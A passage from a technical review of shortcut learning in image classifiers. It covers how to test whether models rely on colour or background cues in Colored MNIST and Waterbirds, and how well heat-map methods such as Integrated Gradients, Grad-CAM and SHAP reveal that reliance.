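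The table gives accuracy in the test environment in per cent, calculated from the error rates that Ahuja and colleagues report.

| Version | Standard, 1,000 training images | Standard, 60,000 training images | IRM, 60,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0 | 28.0 | 67.2 |
| Confounded | 34.8 | 32.4 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid | 34.6 | 40.3 | 67.2 |
| Selection | 52.7 | 91.9 | 90.4 |

With 60,000 training images, standard training scores 28.0% on the original version and 91.9% on the selection version, although colour predicts the label equally well in both. More data helps a great deal in the selection version, where a model that learns to recognise digits no longer needs the colour. Some of the errors with 1,000 images may come from misread digits. In the original version, more data hardly helps standard training, because colour still helps predict the label however well the model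 recognises digits. IRM also needs a lot of data. With 5,000 images of the original version, it scored 25.1%, about the same as the 24.8% of standard training.

The 28.0% also differs from the 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues found with the same flip rates. By the formula above, a result of 28.0% corresponds to following the shape in about 28% of conflicts, compared with 11% for Arjovsky and colleagues' result. Ahuja and colleagues used the same network design but ran standard training for 100 passes over the data to make sure that it converged. Longer training might have led to more memorising, though they didn't test this.

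The confounded version is the most unusual of the four as a test of explanations, because colour alone carries no information about the label. Ahuja and colleagues use red for code 0 and green for code 1, the reverse of the original, and they calculate that 70% of the images with label 1 in the first training environment are red. If high and low digits are equally common, the same calculation shows that 70% of the images with label 0 are red too. Colour helps only in combination with the digit, because green suggests that the label was flipped. The best rule on the pooled training data is to give the label that matches the digit if the image is red and the opposite label if it is green. This rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test environment.

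A model that follows this rule uses colour on every image, but green makes it more likely to predict label 1 for low digits and less likely for high digits. The two effects cancel when averaged over all digits. Checking only whether colour and label correlate would therefore miss the shortcut, as would a concept method that averaged the effect of "green" over the whole dataset. The test accuracy of 32.4% shows that the trained networks did learn to use colour, although less consistently than the best rule does.

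### Other datasets with the same name

Many papers use the name Colored MNIST for datasets with different numbers of classes and colours. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) keeps all ten digits as separate classes and uses ten mean colours. Colour reliably indicates the digit in its labelled training set, so a model that learns colours can reach the same low training loss as one that learns digits. The log-odds calculation doesn't help here because it gives the best way to combine two imperfect features. Either feature is sufficient in this training set, so the model may use one or both.

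IRM needs more than one labelled environment, and this dataset has only one. Kehrenberg and colleagues instead add a second set of images, labelled by colour but not by digit, in which colour and digit are unrelated. A network learns from this set to separate colour from everything else, and can then redraw each training digit without its original colour. A classifier trained on the redrawn digits has to learn their shapes. People can also inspect the redrawn digits to check what the network removed.

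Published correlation strengths are hard to compare across versions of Colored MNIST. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) list a correlation of 0.45 for their ColorMNIST as high, next to 0.7 for Waterbirds. Their Waterbirds figure is the share of each class that appears on its usual background. Under the same definition, 0.45 would be slightly below chance if ColorMNIST had two colours, so their version must use more colours or define the correlation differently. The number alone does not show how much a model could gain from using the colour.

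A paper that tests explanations on Colored MNIST needs to state, beyond the dataset's name, how many classes and colours there are, how often class and colour disagree, whether the labels contain random flips, what determines the colour, and which pixels are coloured. On the last point, Arjovsky and colleagues write only that they colour the image, and Ahuja and colleagues describe the colour in their introduction as a background colour.

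### When colour and shape share their pixels

MNIST digits are light strokes on black. The simplest way to colour one is to put its brightness values into the red or green channel and leave the other channel at zero. Only the strokes take on the colour, so colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A heat map that sums scores over the colour channels can therefore fail to separate them.

Two toy models show how. Let $r_p$ and $g_p$ be the red and green values of pixel $p$:

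$$F_{\text{colour}} = k \sum_p (r_p - g_p) \qquad\qquad F_{\text{shape}} = \sum_p v_p\,(r_p + g_p)$$

The colour model compares the total amounts of red and green and pays no attention to where they are. The shape model treats red and green alike and gives each position its own weight $v_p$. For linear models like these, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline simply multiplies each input value by its weight. On a red digit with brightness $b_p$, the maps summed over channels are

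$$M_{\text{colour}}(p) = k\, b_p \qquad\qquad M_{\text{shape}}(p) = v_p\, b_p$$

Both maps are zero on the black background, so each scores 100% on a measure of how much of the map lies on the digit. An uneven map is weak evidence that a network uses shape. The shape map may emphasise some strokes over others, but a real network that uses colour may also give more weight to some parts of the image.

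Keeping the channels separate doesn't help Integrated Gradients in this example. The green channel of a red digit is zero everywhere, the same as the baseline, so that channel's scores are all zero under both models. The plain gradient differs between the models, because the colour model has $k$ in the red channel and $-k$ in the green one, while the shape model has $v_p$ in both. The tester can see this difference only by keeping the signs and not combining the channels. If the tester adds up the signed channels, $k$ and $-k$ cancel and the colour model's map is blank, even though the model uses only colour.

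Location in the map is more useful for telling colour from shape when the background is coloured. If the digit is white, its red and green values are equal and cancel in the colour model, so that model's map falls entirely on the background. The separation is still imperfect because the strokes also determine which part of the background is visible, and a network can read the digit from that outline. Black digits would match the baseline and not appear in the map at all.

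The same overlap limits training methods that penalise a network when its heat map covers the shortcut, because any coloured strokes they penalise are also part of the digit. Anyone with the original greyscale image can still test the effect of colour by producing the same digit in red and in green and comparing the model's outputs.

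## How to establish that a model relies on the shortcut

A tester can show the model a red and a green copy of the same digit in Colored MNIST, or the same bird on two backgrounds in Waterbirds. The accuracies that papers usually report are easier to obtain, but they leave more room for explanations other than reliance on the shortcut.

### Accuracy on each background

Comparing groups of the same class largely separates the effect of the background from that of class rarity. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, give a ResNet-50's test accuracy in all four Waterbirds groups after standard training, as percentages averaged over five runs.

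| Class | On land | On water | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99.6 | 86.5 | 13.1 |
| Waterbirds | 72.9 | 96.5 | 23.7 |

The model is less accurate on each class when the birds appear on the other class's usual background. A general preference for "landbird" would lower the accuracy on waterbirds, but it wouldn't make landbirds harder to classify on water, so the model must be using the background. The test birds on land are different individuals from those on water, but with at least 642 images in each group, differences between the birds should mostly average out.

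Accuracy changes only when the model's score crosses the threshold between the two classes. If the score is far from the threshold, the background can change it a lot without changing the answer, but if the score is close, a small change is enough. The larger drop for waterbirds may therefore mean only that their scores are closer to the threshold. The accuracy gap also describes whole groups, whereas a heat map explains the model's answer for a single image.

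### Birds and backgrounds on their own

Another approach is to remove the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different pairings of birds and backgrounds, then tested them on birds against uniform grey. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. The grey images form only two groups, one for each class.

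| Training images | Tested on birds with scenery | Tested on birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background for 50% of birds | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Usual background for 95% of birds | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Usual background for all birds | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds got most of its worst group wrong, yet it scored 94% on grey backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions followed the scenery when the two conflicted. A test with birds alone therefore measures what a model can do without the shortcut, which may have little to do with how it behaves when the shortcut is there. The four networks score almost the same in the last column.

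Testing the model on backgrounds alone can overstate how much it relies on them. A bird classifier may give different scores to an empty lake and an empty forest, but it might use the background only when it detects no bird.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training networks to classify the background, with the bird as the shortcut. With the 95% pairing, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on complete images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. With a perfect pairing, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. Networks trained on these images evidently have no fixed bias toward backgrounds, since the bird reduced accuracy about as much when it was the shortcut as the background did in the original task.

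Removing a feature can also introduce a new cue. In the Dominoes datasets, which Kirichenko and colleagues also used, the top half of each image shows a 0 or a 1 as the shortcut, and the bottom half shows the object to classify. Testers remove the shortcut by blacking out the top half. But a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies only on the top half may treat the black area as a 1 and still use that half to classify the image. A grey background might resemble calm water more than forest and cause the same problem in Waterbirds.

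### The swap

The swap avoids blank areas by replacing one background with another. Let $f(\text{bird}, \text{background})$ be the model's logit for "waterbird", which is its score before conversion to a probability. A positive logit means that the model predicts "waterbird". The background effect is the average change when the same bird moves from land to water:

$$E_{\text{background}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{birds}} \left[ f(\text{bird}, \text{water}) - f(\text{bird}, \text{land}) \right]$$

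The bird effect is the average change when a waterbird replaces a landbird on the same background:

$$E_{\text{bird}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{backgrounds}} \left[ f(\text{waterbird}, \text{background}) - f(\text{landbird}, \text{background}) \right]$$

Here is an invented example with one bird of each class:

| Logit for "waterbird" | On water | On land | Change from land to water |
|---|---|---|---|
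| Waterbird | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Landbird | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The background effect is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Replacing the landbird with the waterbird adds 7 on water and 4 on land, so the bird effect is (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5. All four predictions are correct, so accuracy would not reveal the model's reliance on the background.

Changing the background from land to water raises the logit by 4 for the waterbird but by only 1 for the landbird. The difference of 3 is the interaction between bird and background, and it makes their separate contributions harder to determine. Going from the landbird on land to the waterbird on water raises the logit by 8. If the background changes first, it contributes 1 and the bird 7. If the bird changes first, each contributes 4. Averaging over both orders gives 2.5 for the background and 5.5 for the bird, which add up to 8, but a heat map that gave the background an eighth of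 the credit, or half, would also be defensible.

A tester should report the effect for each class as well as the mean. In the confounded version of Colored MNIST, for example, the colour effects for high and low digits can cancel out when averaged.

In Waterbirds the interaction may be small. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a model's logits for complete images with its logits for the same birds on grey and the same backgrounds without birds. The sum of the two partial logits was a good approximation of the full one:

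$$f(\text{bird}, \text{background}) \approx h(\text{bird}) + k(\text{background})$$

If this held exactly, the interaction would be zero and a given change of background would have the same effect on every bird. It would also explain the high scores on grey, because without scenery only $h$ distinguishes the images. The evidence comes from scatter plots for one trained model, so the interaction still needs measuring in other models.

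The published Waterbirds images show each bird only once, so a tester has to make the pairs by cutting out the birds with the CUB masks and pasting them onto new scenes. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the original dataset code and saved the birds and backgrounds separately, which provides everything needed for a swap. The birds should come from the test set, because a network may have memorised the training images. Each bird also needs several water scenes and several land scenes, since a pond and an open ocean may have different effects. As a control, the tester can replace one lake with another. If that moves the logit as much as replacing the lake with a forest, the model is responding to details of the scenes rather than the difference between water and land.

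The swap measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two kinds of scenery, such as colour, brightness, texture and the presence of a horizon, so it doesn't show which of them the model uses.

### What a network encodes and what it uses

Some researchers instead train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict the background from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer encodes the background, but the network's output may not depend on it.

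The last layer shows why. Let $z$ be the activity just before it, so that the logit is $f = w \cdot z + c$, with weights $w$ and a constant $c$. The background effect is then

$$E_{\text{background}} = w \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{birds}} \left[ z(\text{bird}, \text{water}) - z(\text{bird}, \text{land}) \right]$$

A probe can detect the background if $\delta$ is large compared with the other variation in $z$, regardless of $w$. If $w$ is orthogonal to $\delta$, the background effect is zero, however accurate the probe is.

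Last-layer retraining changes $w$ and leaves $z$ alone. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the usual skewed data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Draw equally many images from each group of a held-out set, so that the background no longer predicts the class.
4. Train a new linear layer on these images, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
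5. Repeat with ten random draws and average the weights.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied the same procedure to many other networks. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50s on Waterbirds. All but one started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

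| Training before the last layer was replaced | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Standard, without the 240 exceptions | Kirichenko and colleagues | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| Standard, from random weights | Kirichenko and colleagues | 6.9 | 53.9 |
| Standard | Izmailov and colleagues | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | Izmailov and colleagues | 90.6 | 90.0 |
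| ImageNet only | Izmailov and colleagues | – | 88.2 |

In the row without the exceptions, the new last layer still learned from a balanced part of the training set that included them. This differs from Roder and Schweighofer's test on Waterbirds-100.

Group DRO beats standard training by more than 20 points before retraining and has no advantage afterwards. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mainly improves how the last layer weights the features and hardly changes the features themselves.

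These results also show that a successful probe proves little about whether a model relies on the shortcut. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the last layer doesn't make the shortcut any harder to read from the network. A probe on $z$ would therefore give the same result for the model with a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% and the one with 92.9%. Izmailov and colleagues also found that training on Waterbirds didn't consistently make the background easier or harder to read, so the network already encoded the background before it had a "waterbird" output that could depend on it. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because a more flexible probe might find it.

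### Doubts about last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues take the recovered accuracy as evidence that standard training teaches a network the core feature even when the network relies on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, however, most of that accuracy seems to come from pretraining on ImageNet. The frozen pretrained network reached 88.2% with a new last layer, without any other training on Waterbirds, while the network that started from random weights reached only 53.9%. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

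Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on a version of Colored MNIST with five classes, five colours and no flipped labels. When colour matched the class in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 77.3%. When colour matched the class in 95% of images, retraining raised it from 40.8% to 91.6%. These gains suggest that the network had learned about the digits as well as the colours, but features learned for one task can also be useful for another. In a control with Dominoes, a network trained only on the top halves, which show a 0 or a 1, classified the bottom halves with up to 92.5% accuracy after retraining. So part of the 77.3% may come from general-purpose features that the network learned for some reason other than recognising digits.

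Theory also suggests limits to what retraining can recover. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), standard training learns the core feature only if that feature is a much less noisy guide to the label than the shortcut. In the original Colored MNIST, colour is the less noisy guide, so retraining might recover less there. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task with a simple shortcut and a more complex core feature, and proves that the shortcut always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. It also notes that deep feature reweighting assumes networks learn both features, and that nobody has justified this assumption theoretically.

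It is also unclear whether retraining the last layer removes the model's reliance on the shortcut. Le and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment and raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. They also retrained a classifier of skin lesions whose shortcut was a coloured patch on the skin, present only in benign cases. Some neurons that kept a large weight responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can change such a neuron's weight, but it can't separate the two signals the neuron carries. This evidence comes from activation maps, a kind of heat map, which Le and colleagues concede may be inaccurate.

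For Waterbirds, the accuracies for each combination of bird and background are better evidence. After retraining, the model's accuracy was still 4.2 points lower for landbirds on water than on land, and 2.5 points lower for waterbirds on land than on water. The model relies on the background much less than before, but probably still relies on it to some extent.

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove background information from a frozen ResNet-50. A linear classifier on all 2,048 neurons had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 neurons whose Integrated Gradients maps lay most on the bird raised it to 67.7%. They reached 81.7% only by learning new combinations of neurons that separated bird from background, using the background labels as a guide. Individual neurons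 in this network apparently encode much about both bird and background, which makes the background hard to remove even for someone who knows it's there.

### Pretraining, architecture and training time

Networks trained on the same images can rely on the background to very different degrees. Among the 78 models that Izmailov and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, many had a worst-group accuracy of around 20%, while a large pretrained ConvNext, a modern convolutional network, reached 88.9% with standard training. They saw no general difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

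How much a model relies on the shortcut also depends on its training settings, which interact. Sagawa and colleagues compared different weight penalties. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1% when they randomly cropped and flipped the training images, but only from 73.4% to 66.4% when they didn't. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that high learning rates make networks more robust to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues saw no clear difference when they tripled the learning rate, though that change may be too small to show the effect.

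Reliance also changes during training. In the synthetic tasks of *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks stopped learning more of the shortcut once their output followed the core feature more closely than the shortcut. On Waterbirds, longer training can increase reliance again. Izmailov and colleagues found that Group DRO scored about 91% when they stopped at the best validation result and 68% at the end of the full run. With a new last layer, the early-stopped and fully trained networks scored 90% and 88%, so most of the drop came from the last layer, and the earlier layers still contained the information about the birds.

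Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose a theory of when a network abandons a shortcut. Suppose one set of parameters fits the training data by using the shortcut and another does so by using the core feature, and the shortcut needs larger parameters. The weight penalty shrinks the squared size $V$ of the parameters by a factor of about $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The time to get from one solution to the other is then roughly

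$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda} \ln \frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{core}}}$$

With a weak penalty, the network should keep using the shortcut for a long time. With a moderate penalty, it should switch away from the shortcut after a delay. A very strong penalty should prevent it from learning anything.

To test the theory, Truong and Truong added borders to the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the border's colour to indicate the class. Accuracy on images without borders was 78.2% when the colour matched the class in half the training images, 58.5% when it matched in 95% of them, and 10.2%, about chance, when it always matched. With a 95% match, four different architectures trained with the same settings scored between 50.5% and 78.1%, in one run each.

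The evidence for the proposed mechanism is much weaker. The delay didn't shrink in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and accuracy without borders was 58–69% with weak penalties and 55–58% with moderate ones, although the theory predicts that moderate penalties help. The preprint is also inconsistent about which solution has the larger parameters. On Waterbirds, a small network had a worst-group accuracy of 7–9% at every penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0. Truong and Truong attribute this to the background's presence at every level of the network, but the result is also close to the 6.9% of the ResNet-50 that started from random weights, so fewer than 5,000 images may be too few to learn birds from scratch. Nobody can yet calculate how much a model relies on the shortcut from its training settings, so a tester has to measure it in the network that the explanation is about.

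### The greyscale network and the clean model

The greyscale network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST is the limiting case, because it receives the same grey image for the red and green versions of a digit. Its colour effect is therefore exactly zero for every digit, regardless of its architecture, how long it is trained, or how well colour predicts the label.

Bell and colleagues use this case to argue that a measure of the correlation in the data isn't enough. They compare a model $M_{\text{ERM}}$ from standard training with a model $M_{\text{RW}}$ whose training gave small groups more weight:

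$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels of the worst test group. $K$ is large if discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels in that group much more probable. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with grey. They designed $K$ to compare datasets, and as a measure of one model's reliance it has a drawback. Giving small groups more weight also makes up for the rarity of waterbirds, so part of $K$ may have nothing to do with the background.

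A clean model allows a closer comparison because its training data differs only in how birds are paired with backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues made such data by replacing just enough backgrounds for each class to appear equally often on land and water, while keeping the birds and class sizes the same. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% with these images and 73.8% with the 95% pairing. Waterbirds are equally rare in both training sets, so their rarity can't explain the difference.

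The network trained on birds against grey had no planted shortcut in its training data, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds images was only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained with the 95% pairing. The unfamiliar scenery may have lowered its accuracy. A tester should therefore train the clean Waterbirds model on scenery that doesn't predict the class, and the clean Colored MNIST model on random colours. A tester can compare the greyscale network's accuracy with a colour network's, but can't compare their heat maps channel by channel.

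Even a clean model may have a background effect, for example from habitats it learned on ImageNet. Subtracting the clean model's background effect from the shortcut-trained model's leaves the part that the planted pairing caused. Logits can be larger in one network than another for reasons unrelated to the background, so it's safer to compare the background's share of the total effect, which was 31% (2.5 out of 8) in the invented example. An explanation method should show a corresponding difference between the two models. If it highlights the water equally in both, but the swap shows that only one model uses it, the highlighting can't be evidence of reliance. Networks also vary between training runs, so the comparison needs several models of each kind.

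## Do heat maps point to the shortcut?

Once swapping backgrounds has shown that a model relies on the background, a correct heat map should put at least some of its weight there. Testers need a score to check this, and the usual scores can give conflicting results for the same map.

### Scoring a map against a mask

A mask marks the pixels that belong to a feature, such as the background in Waterbirds. The simplest score is the share of the map's total that falls inside the mask $R$:

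$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} |s_p|}{\sum_{p} |s_p|}$$

where $s_p$ is the score of pixel $p$. Zhou and colleagues use this version. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, use one that counts only positive scores, known as the energy-based pointing game (EPG).

The share of a map's total score that falls on the background depends heavily on the size of the mask. If the bird covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image, a map that gives every pixel the same score puts 80% of its total on the background, whatever the model uses. If each bird pixel scores 2 and each background pixel scores 1, the background still gets 80 of the 120 units, or 67%, even though the map clearly highlights the bird.

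The 67% may be correct. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, so with that method the background as a whole may well have contributed more than the bird. But the 67% isn't evidence that the method found the shortcut, because a map unrelated to the model would have put a larger share on the background. The tester can compare the share with the mask's area or, better, with the share that the same method produces for a clean model.

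Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap instead. The tester picks a threshold, keeps the pixels that score above it, and divides the number of pixels in both this set and the mask by the number in either. In the example, a threshold between the two scores keeps only the 20 bird pixels, and the IoU with the background is 0. A slightly lower threshold keeps all 100 pixels, and the IoU is 0.8. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, avoid the threshold by comparing the map $M$ with the mask $B$ pixel by pixel:

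$$\text{IoU}(M, B) = \frac{\sum_p \min(M_p, B_p)}{\sum_p \max(M_p, B_p)}$$

Rescaling the map so that bird pixels have the value 1 and background pixels 0.5 gives a score of 40/100, or 0.4. The score still increases with the highlighted area, because a map of all ones would score 0.8.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the map with a reference map that shows what the tester expects. It comes from research on image quality and works on small windows of the two images. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

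$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A high SSIM means that the map resembles the reference, so the result is only as good as the reference.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

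Adebayo and colleagues scored 15 attribution methods this way, on a small convolutional network they had trained to tell birds on sky from dogs on bamboo. When shown plain sky or bamboo with no animal, the network chose the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had learned to tell the backgrounds apart.

They used two references. The ideal reference gives full weight to every background pixel and none to the animal. The relaxed reference is the method's own map of the same background without the animal, with the animal's area set to zero. The table gives the mean SSIM over 190 images for eight of the methods.

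| Method | Ideal reference | Relaxed reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

VarGrad replaces SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies of the image with the variance. LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. SHAP fits the model so that the scores approximate Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels and drops negative signals on the way.

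All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed reference, while a map of random noise scored about 0.000003. These scores do not fully support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the methods identify the background shortcut.

The methods rank very differently on the two references. VarGrad is the best of the 15 on the relaxed reference and almost the worst on the ideal one, probably because squaring values or taking their variance leaves most of a map near zero, with a few sharp peaks. Such a map is very different from a mask with a solid block of ones, but closely resembles another peaky map from the same method.

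The relaxed reference also makes the test partly circular, because the test checks whether a method gives the background the same map with and without an animal in front. An edge detector that ignores the network would produce nearly the same map for both images outside the animal's area. Guided Backpropagation is close to such a detector. In another experiment in the same paper, methods of its family produced the same maps even after the network's later layers were given random weights, yet here Guided Backpropagation scores within 0.01 of the plain gradient.

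Random noise is also a weak baseline. Adebayo and colleagues compared two networks' maps for the same image, where one network had been trained with the right label for that image and the other with the wrong label. The SSIM between the maps was between 0.73 and 0.99. So two maps can easily reach 0.8 just because they come from the same method and image.

Zhou and colleagues also have some evidence for their objection to the ideal map. A model they trained on the same data reached high accuracy on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone.

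### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people reject a faulty model. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw images of dog breeds with the model's predictions and heat maps. They then rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and chose a reason from a list or wrote their own. The table gives the median ratings.

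| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with a background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the normal model and the shortcut model, although this method had one of the higher SSIM scores. With the other two methods, the median fell from 4 for the normal model to 2 for the shortcut model, so those maps made people more suspicious. For each method, most participants said the shortcut model's map didn't highlight the part they expected. Even so, the ratings varied widely, and some people recommended the shortcut model.

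Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see its wrong predictions. They would not see such errors from a model with a shortcut while the shortcut holds, which is when a heat map would be most useful. For the normal model, only 30% of participants with Gradient and 40% with SmoothGrad gave as their reason that the map highlighted what they expected. An odd map is a poor reason to reject a model if people often find the maps of a sound model odd too.

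### Two models and the same picture

Comparing two models on the same picture avoids most of the problems with area and edges, because both are the same in the two maps. Yang and Kim built a dataset for such comparisons. They cut out 10 kinds of objects from one photograph collection and pasted them at random places onto 10 kinds of scenes from another, making 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. Each object was between a third and a half the size of the scene. They labeled every image with both its object and its scene, so they could train one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

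Before any heat map was used, each network was tested to see which feature it depends on. The object network was right on 91.1% of the complete images, 93.1% with the scene replaced by grey and 9.7% with the object removed. The scene network was right on 94.0% of the complete images, 95.5% with the object removed and 9.8% with only the object left on grey. Chance is 10%, so each network needs its own feature. Each also does slightly better when the other feature is removed.

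A good method should therefore give the object a much higher score under the object network than under the scene network. Yang and Kim measure this with the model contrast score. If $G(f)$ is the average score per object pixel under model $f$, over the images it classifies correctly, then

$$\text{contrast} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Among the heat maps, Grad-CAM had the highest contrast. Only the concept method TCAV scored higher. SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient.

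In a second experiment, the object was a real shortcut. Yang and Kim trained ten networks to classify scenes. For the first, they pasted a dog into every training image of one scene class, for the second into every image of two classes, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forest was always one of the classes with the dog. When it was the only one, the dog identified the class, and removing the dog from the test images lowered accuracy on bamboo forest from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had the dog, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The drop was 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had the dog and close to zero when seven or more did, so the networks seem to have stopped relying on the dog rather suddenly.

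Grad-CAM and TCAV followed these drops closely. The other methods changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's outline in every map, whether or not the network used the dog. The Guided Backpropagation result is more useful for studying shortcuts, because a tester who saw only one map, from a network that did use the dog, would have credited the method with detecting that use.

Two further measures each use a single model. The first is how often a method scores the pasted object lower than the scenery it covers, as it should for the scene network trained with objects in every class. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did this most often, and guessing would do it half the time. For the second, Yang and Kim altered the pixels of a dog until adding it to a picture left the network's output almost unchanged. In one example, the output moved by 0.2, compared with a total size of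 31.9. Most methods still changed their score for the dog's area by more than 10% in over 80% of images, but Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were exceptions.

Integrated Gradients did badly here, probably because it multiplies by the pixel values. This tends to make anything bright appear in the map, even if the network doesn't use it. The simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input has the same problem. The plain gradient avoids these false positives but had low model contrast, so it's better at leaving an unused object unmarked than at showing which of two models uses it. Grad-CAM did well on all three scores, but its coarse grid may have suited objects this large, and the result might not hold for a small mark in a corner.

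### Making the shortcut the only clue

The model contrast shows whether a map moves in the right direction, but not how much of the map should lie on the feature. Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the shortcut the only useful information in the data:

1. Take images of two bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, otherwise flip it.
2. Alter the images that now have the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others as they are.
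3. Train a network, and test it on new images made in the same way.

A network that ignores the alteration can't be expected to exceed an accuracy of $r$ (for $r$ of at least 0.5), so a network that does much better must be using the alteration. At $r = 0.5$, the labels are random with respect to the birds, and a network with near-perfect accuracy relies almost entirely on the altered area. Nearly 100% of the attribution in a correct heat map should then lie in that area, whatever its size.

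The first step is the same as the label flip in Colored MNIST, with $r = 0.75$. If half the labels were flipped instead of a quarter, the digit's shape would carry no information about the label, so the best predictor would use only colour. This would not solve the problem that colour and shape share the same pixels.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar species. They used five kinds of alteration (watermark, blur, pixel noise, changed brightness and shifted hue) and tested Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The results below at $r = 0.5$ cover only the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

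No method consistently put close to 100% of its map on the altered area. SHAP did best, with 69% of its map on areas that covered 40% of the image on average. This is clearly better than the 40% a random map would have scored, and it means SHAP scored the average pixel inside the area about 3.3 times as high as the average pixel outside it. But nearly a third of the map lay on pixels that had almost no effect on the prediction.

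SHAP on watermarks was the only combination in which the share of the heat map on the altered area rose steadily with the network's accuracy during training, as it should when the network comes to rely more on the alteration. For hue, brightness and the other alterations, the trend was weak or noisy with every method.

Heat maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. The network probably detects the watermark and predicts the negative class when it finds none. Methods like LIME hide parts of an image and record the effect on the prediction, so they can cover a watermark but can't add one. Waterbirds avoids this problem because every bird stands in front of either land or water.

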